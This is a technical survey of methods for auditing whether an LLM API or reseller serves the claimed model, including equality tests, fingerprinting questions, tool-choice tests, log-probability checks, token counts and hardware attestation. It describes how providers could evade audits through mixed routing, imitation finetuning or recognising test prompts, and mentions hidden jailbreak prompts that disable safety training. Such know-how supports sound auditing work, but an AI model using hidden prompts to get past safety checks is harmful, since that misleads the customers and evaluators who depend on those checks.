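Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced the test that later researchers most often use as a baseline. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and the reference, collects several replies to each prompt from both, and counts the positions at which two replies contain the same token. If $\bar{k}$ is the average count over pairs of replies to the same prompt, the test statistic is

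$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}(\text{ref}, \text{ref}) + \bar{k}(\text{service}, \text{service}) - 2\,\bar{k}(\text{ref}, \text{service})$$

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose two reference replies match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two service replies at 14, and a reference reply and a service reply at 9. The statistic is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both sides ran the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero.

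Software shuffles the labels "reference" and "service" among the replies and recalculates the statistic, typically 1,000 times, to find out how large a value could arise by chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the observed one.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a short Wikipedia excerpt, with ten replies per prompt. The test had a median power of 77.4% against lower-precision copies and watermarked models. It also detected finetuning, which planted keys are meant to survive, more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when these were programming examples unrelated to the test prompts.

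The researchers then audited 31 endpoints from nine companies that sold access to four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints returned text that differed significantly from the output of Meta's published weights. For some, the difference was larger than it would have been for an entirely different model.

In some cases, the test performs worse than the median. When Cai and colleagues tried it on 8-bit copies of smaller models, it usually flagged them about 5% of the time, no more often than it flags honest services. It can also react to trivial differences. Zhu and colleagues found that a version comparing characters flagged Hugging Face's Mistral 7B service in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

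### Five short questions

Very short answers make an audit cheaper and easier to analyse. Miao and colleagues use five questions, two in Chinese and three in English, to ask the model to pick from a small set such as letters, numbers or colours. The auditor sends the service each question 50 times, 250 requests in total, and compares the answers with 1,000 stored reference answers per question. Replies that don't fit the format count as a separate category.

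A chi-squared test compares the two sets of answers to each question. Suppose the reference model answered "blue" 600 times, "green" 300 times and "red" 100 times, while the service answered 20, 20 and 10 times. If both had the same preferences, the pooled counts would predict about 29.5, 15.2 and 5.2 answers from the service. The statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

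$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}} \approx 9.3$$

The sum covers both the service and the reference. With three possible answers, the p-value is about 0.009.

The auditor then combines the p-values $p_1, \dots, p_5$ from the five questions with the Cauchy combination test:

$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p_{\text{combined}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

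The tangent turns a small p-value into a large number, so one revealing question can outweigh several uninformative ones. If the other four p-values were 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the combined value would be just under 0.05, roughly five times the smallest one. The service would then fail the test.

The formula has a weakness at the other end of the range, where a p-value near 1 contributes a large negative number. The published procedure assigns a p-value of exactly 1 when both sides always give the same single answer to a question. Used unchanged, that value would cancel any evidence from the other four questions, so the software has to cap it or drop the question.

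Miao and colleagues tested 16 models in all 240 pairings of a claimed model and a different one served in its place. For most pairs, the average combined p-value was between 0.0001 and 0.001. It was highest, at about 0.005, when Tencent's Hy3 was served in place of GLM-5.3. Across four models, the estimated cost was $0.003 to $0.048 per audit, plus a one-time cost of $0.06 to $0.96 to collect the reference answers.

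For those four models, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. That figure averages over 16 cases for each claimed model, and only one of the 16 is an honest service. A test that rejected every service would still score 94%, and a score of 99.5% is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 8%.

The stored answers can also suggest which model replaced the claimed one. For each candidate $s$ and diverted share $q$, the software calculates how likely the observed answers would be:

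$$\ell(s, q) = \sum_{j}\sum_{z} n_j(z) \log\left[(1-q)\,\hat{\theta}_{0,j}(z) + q\,\hat{\theta}_{s,j}(z)\right]$$

Here $n_j(z)$ is the number of times the service gave answer $z$ to question $j$, and $\hat{\theta}_{0,j}$ and $\hat{\theta}_{s,j}$ are the answer frequencies of the claimed model and the candidate. The best estimate is the pair $(s, q)$ with the highest value.

In simulations of full substitution, the method identified the right model 99.9% of the time with ten answers per question. Estimating the share of requests sent to a substitute takes more data. When that share was half, the typical error was 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 with 200. Every simulation included the true substitute among the candidates. If it is missing, the method will identify the wrong model, as LLMmap probably did when it matched two GPT-5 endpoints to GLM-4-9B-Chat.

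The short questions don't solve the problem of hidden instructions. Even minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a slightly different temperature, made some models fail often. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under the larger changes, which included giving the model a persona or telling it to prefer the last option.

### Obscure facts

Fang and colleagues look for answers that stay the same when the instructions change. Their method, KBF, uses facts at the edge of what the reference model knows, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Most models agree on well-known facts, and a model's guesses about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. KBF uses questions between these extremes that the reference model answers consistently, whether correctly or not, but other models often answer differently.

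The reference model proposes the facts itself, in 15 subjects. Software asks about each one again at different settings and keeps it only if the answers agree. It usually also drops questions that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answers the same way. The auditor then puts the remaining questions to the reference model once more to measure how often it contradicts its stored answers, and calculates an upper limit $p_0$ on that rate with 99% confidence. If the service disagrees with $k$ of $n$ stored answers, it fails when

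$$P(X \geq k) < 0.05, \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p_0)$$

GPT-5.4, for example, contradicted itself on about 5 of 317 questions. This gives a $p_0$ of about 4.1%, so a service would fail with 20 or more disagreements. Cheap substitutes usually disagree far more often than such a limit allows. GPT-4.1-nano disagreed with each of six flagship models on 72% to 79% of their questions.

KBF detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price class and flagged none of 16 honest services. It missed 13 of 85 substitutions by a model from a higher price class, because a stronger model also correctly answers many of the questions that a weaker one gets right. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not including the work of preparing the questions.

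The stability that protects honest services also makes KBF miss some changes. It flagged none of nine hosts of GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, although several served 8-bit or 4-bit copies. A more sensitive test, which compared the answers question by question, distinguished three of the five GLM-4.7 hosts from the reference.

Mixed routing is also harder to detect. With two rounds of questions, KBF reached 95% power only when the provider diverted 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to a model in the same class. The questions also become less reliable over time. When the researchers retested 11 endpoints after 179 days, GLM-5's rate of disagreement with its own earlier answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%, so a check using the old questions would have failed an honest reseller.

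In an audit of 11 reseller platforms, KBF flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, ten of which were selling Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Seven platforms offered these models at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper Opus offer failed on five platforms and the more expensive offer on one. For Sonnet, the counts were two and one. Because the audit compares offers from the same sellers, it is better evidence than the earlier audits that low prices signal substitution, but seven platforms are too few to settle the question.

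### Choices between tools

Many services run models as agents, which can call outside tools such as a calendar or an email program. Some of these services return the tool call but no text, so *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares which tool a model chooses when several would do the job equally well. One test offers equivalent tools for Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and asks the model to send a message, but doesn't specify a provider. Models have consistent preferences in such cases, which the researchers attribute to the models' training.

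The auditor gives the model 20 such tasks 50 times each, with the tools in random order, and calculates how often it picks each tool. The test statistic is the sum of the squared differences between the service's frequencies and the reference's, and the p-value again comes from shuffling the labels. An audit takes 1,000 requests and typically costs less than $1.

The test distinguished the models in all 630 pairs drawn from 36 open-weight models and never flagged a model as different from itself. It worked equally well on a smaller set of models when the researchers replaced the tools' names with random strings. Nine OpenAI models resold through OpenRouter all matched the same models on OpenAI's official service.

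Wang and colleagues also tried to evade their own test by finetuning a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one's choices on 48 tasks. The model passed on those tasks but failed on 12 new ones, so auditors should keep some tasks private. Mixed routing, which sends only some requests to the substitute model, was more effective. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o, the test detected the substitution at 60% of requests but not at 50%. When GPT-5.4-mini replaced GPT-5.4, it detected the substitution at 70% but not at 60%. The researchers say this limits the benefit of substitution, but a reseller who can send half of all requests to a cheaper model without detection still saves a great deal.

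### Is a hidden prompt a false alarm?

Two groups measured how often these tests flag the right model when a provider adds its own instructions. Wang and colleagues gave each of five small models three system prompts, and Fang and colleagues ran each of five commercial models in six configurations:

| Test | Right model flagged, Wang and colleagues | Right model flagged, Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
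| Model Equality Testing | 10 of 15 | 29 of 30 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 8 of 15 | not tested |
| LLMmap | 3 of 15 | 19 of 30 |
| IRIS | not tested | 6 of 30 |
| AgentProv | 1 of 15 | not tested |
| KBF | not tested | 0 of 30 |

Each group's own method comes out best in its own comparison, and the results depend on details of the set-up. Wang and colleagues turned LLMmap into a statistical test, while Fang and colleagues checked which stored model was nearest and also varied the temperature. At a temperature of zero, Model Equality Testing flagged four of Fang and colleagues' five models even without added instructions, so those instructions explain only part of its result. It is still clearly sensitive to prompts, since a system prompt consisting of a single space was enough for it to flag three of the five models in Wang and colleagues' study.

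Both groups count these results as false positives because the weights were the right ones. But under the equality hypothesis from the start of this report, a service with a hidden system prompt should fail. KBF and AgentProv suit a customer who suspects that a cheaper model was substituted but doesn't mind a reseller's added instructions. A test that passes services with such instructions is a poor choice for a safety evaluator, because the instructions could tell the model to ignore its safety training.

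Of nine open-weight models tested on OpenRouter, AgentProv passed seven, the rank-based test two and Model Equality Testing one. Five of the endpoints reported more prompt tokens than the auditors had sent, which suggests hidden instructions, and AgentProv passed four of these. Nobody outside the companies running the endpoints knows which models they were serving, so the results can't show which test was right.

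### Ranking replies with the reference weights

With a private copy of the claimed model, an auditor can calculate how typical each reply is. The rank-based uniformity test from Zhu and colleagues uses this to get information out of a single reply per prompt. Its four steps are:

1. The auditor sends a prompt to the service once and to the reference model 100 times.
2. For each token in a reply, the reference model's probabilities show whether it was the most likely choice, the second most likely and so on. The reply's score is the average logarithm of these positions. A reply whose three tokens were the first, first and fourth choices scores $(\ln 1 + \ln 1 + \ln 4)/3 \approx 0.46$.
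3. The auditor calculates the share of the 100 reference replies that scored lower than the service's reply. If it beats 37 of them, its rank is 0.37. A random number breaks ties.
4. After 100 different prompts, the auditor checks whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The ranks should be even because, if the service runs the reference model, its reply is simply one more draw from the same source. It is then equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between. A substitute that often picks words the reference model finds unlikely will have too many ranks near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the deviation by sorting the ranks into $u_1 \leq \dots \leq u_n$ and comparing them with evenly spaced values:

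$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u_i - \frac{i - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Even ranks don't prove that the models are the same, because two models could produce different text with the same pattern of scores.

Unlike tests that repeat the same question, the method sends each prompt only once, and the researchers took the prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. A provider would therefore find it hard to pick out the audit prompts and route them to the right model.

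To measure the test's performance under mixed routing, Zhu and colleagues averaged its power over all diverted shares from 0 to 100%. A test that caught every share above 36% and none below would score 0.64. One that flagged 5% of services at random would score 0.05.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
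| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Right model with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Pooling replies reveals some 4-bit copies that text classifiers might miss, but it misses most 8-bit copies. The test is much better at finding hidden prompts that disable a model's safety training. It also detected finetuning on only 500 examples after the first pass through the data.

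Because it needs published weights, the test can't check Claude, Gemini or most GPT models.

### Comparing probabilities directly

If the service returns log probabilities, the auditor can compare them with those of a private copy of the model. An auditor counting words in sampled replies would need about 20,000 replies to detect, with 80% power, that a word has a probability of 51% rather than 50%, whereas the log probability shows the difference in one request. Cai and colleagues conclude that, where log probabilities are available, comparing them gives stronger guarantees than any test of text alone.

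Even identical weights don't give identical log probabilities, however, because computers round the result of each calculation, which makes a sum depend on the order in which its numbers are added. In 16-bit arithmetic, numbers just above 1,024 have to be whole. Adding 0.4 to 1,024 twice, one addition at a time, therefore gives 1,024. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,024 plus 0.8 rounds up to 1,025. Different graphics chips and serving programs add numbers in different orders, and the order can also depend on how many other requests the machine is handling. These small errors build up over the model's layers.

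The auditor therefore has to run the reference model on several kinds of hardware and software, measure how much its log probabilities vary, and flag only larger differences. Any change to the model that shifts the log probabilities by less than this variation will go undetected.

Tests based on text are less affected. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of Nvidia chip, the rank-based test flagged a difference in 6% to 9% of trials and Model Equality Testing in 8% to 14%. The intended rate for both was 5%.

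Few auditors can use log probabilities, because many owners withhold them and, according to Fang and colleagues, resellers rarely pass them on. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can also get the log probabilities from the real model if it recognises a test prompt.

### Token counts

Most services report how many tokens a prompt contained so that customers can check their bills. Models with different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so these counts seem to offer a fingerprint that takes almost no extra work to collect. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested whether the counts can show that two models belong to the same family.

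The method sends 30 texts, including program code, emoji and several languages, to both endpoints and subtracts one endpoint's token count from the other's for each text. The score is the share of texts with the most common difference, because a hidden system prompt of fixed length adds the same number of tokens to each of an endpoint's counts. If one endpoint reports 12, 20 and 31 tokens for three texts and the other reports 15, 23 and 34, the difference is always 3 and the score is 1.

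On 12 pairs of models used for development, the scores perfectly separated related pairs from unrelated ones. Chen then fixed the threshold at 0.725 and applied it to 12 new pairs. Only six gave usable results, because the other endpoints limited the number of requests, left out the token counts or refused the account. Four of the six were related, and the method recognised only two of them. Two versions of Qwen 3.8 scored 0.54 and two of DeepSeek V4 scored 0.43. The method correctly rejected both unrelated pairs, but two cases are too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably.

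The failure came from equating a shared tokenizer and prompt format with a shared family. An auditor checking whether a host has substituted a cheaper model faces the opposite problem, because close relatives can match perfectly. The 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Ministral scored exactly 1, so a host could swap one for the other without changing any of the counts. A dishonest provider can also report false numbers.

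Token counts are more useful for the narrower task of finding added instructions. Wang and colleagues compared the token counts reported by 75 OpenRouter endpoints with the counts the official prompt format should produce, and 44% differed.

### Version labels

A provider could solve part of the problem by stating exactly which version of a model answered. Ristea and Mavroudis draw a comparison with Git, a version-control system that identifies each saved version by a hash of its contents, so the identifier always refers to the same files. Programmers also use branch names, which they routinely point at newer files. Names of hosted models work like branch names, but safety evaluations and regulations treat them as fixed.

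The researchers call an identifier stable if it leads to the same configuration every time, for all the users and the whole period a claim is meant to cover. They collected `system_fingerprint` labels for six OpenAI model names, including dated versions, and found that none of the names was stable by this standard. They concluded that such labels can't reliably tie a safety finding to the system an evaluator tested.

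The labels could still help an honest company's customers notice that something has changed, if the company explained what each one meant. But they can't expose a dishonest company, because a label is ordinary text that the provider adds to the reply. A reseller could copy one from the official service and attach it to another model's answer.

### Attestation

Attestation replaces the provider's word with a statement signed by hardware. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or change. The check works roughly as follows:

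1. As the protected software starts, the hardware calculates a hash of its code. That software then hashes the model's weights.
2. The auditor sends a random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old statement.
3. The hardware signs the hashes and the random number with a secret key tied to the chip.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

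Changing a single bit of the weights changes their hash, so this check detects an 8-bit copy that behavioural tests would miss. It covers a system prompt only if the software also hashes the prompt.

The auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the security of its chips, and know which hash belongs to the claimed model. Anyone can calculate the hash of published weights. If the model is closed, an evaluator with access before release could record its hash and later compare it with the public service's hash. This would give safety findings the fixed reference that Ristea and Mavroudis ask for.

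Somebody also has to inspect the protected software to confirm that it answers from those weights. Each reply needs proof, such as a signature, that it came from the attested machine. Otherwise a provider could show the auditor one attested machine and send most customers to other machines.

Cai and colleagues see trusted hardware as a way to prove a model's integrity. It reduces performance less than zero-knowledge proofs, whose overhead is substantial for large models, but it requires particular hardware and the provider's cooperation. Fang and colleagues write that such methods give stronger guarantees than any behavioural test, but only once the provider has deployed them. A customer who suspects a reseller can't impose hardware attestation from outside, so Ristea and Mavroudis treat attestation and behavioural tests as complementary.

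### What each check needs and supports

| Check | What the auditor needs | What a failure supports | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Replies from a trusted endpoint or copy, sampled with the same settings | The model, its instructions or its settings differ | No large difference on these prompts; 8-bit copies may pass |
| Five short questions | Stored answers from a trusted endpoint | The same, on five questions | An entirely different model is unlikely, unless the provider recognised the test |
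| KBF | A trusted endpoint and recent questions | The model probably differs, or the official one has changed | A cheaper model is unlikely to be answering most requests; quantized copies may pass |
| AgentProv | A trusted endpoint that supports tools | The model probably differs, or a long hidden prompt is affecting it | The tool choices match; half of the requests may still go elsewhere |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Published weights and hardware to run them | The model, its instructions or its settings differ | No large difference on ordinary prompts; 8-bit copies may pass |
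| Log-probability comparison | Published weights and a service that returns log probabilities | The difference exceeds normal hardware noise | Any change on these prompts is smaller than that noise |
| Token counts | Counts reported by both services | The tokenizer, prompt format or hidden instructions differ | These match, if the counts are honest; the model may be a smaller relative |
| Version label | A label from the provider | The provider reports a different configuration | The provider reports the same configuration |
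| Attestation | Trusted hardware, the expected hashes and the provider's cooperation | The software or weights differ from the expected ones, or the proof is invalid | The expected software and weights produced the replies that carry the proof |
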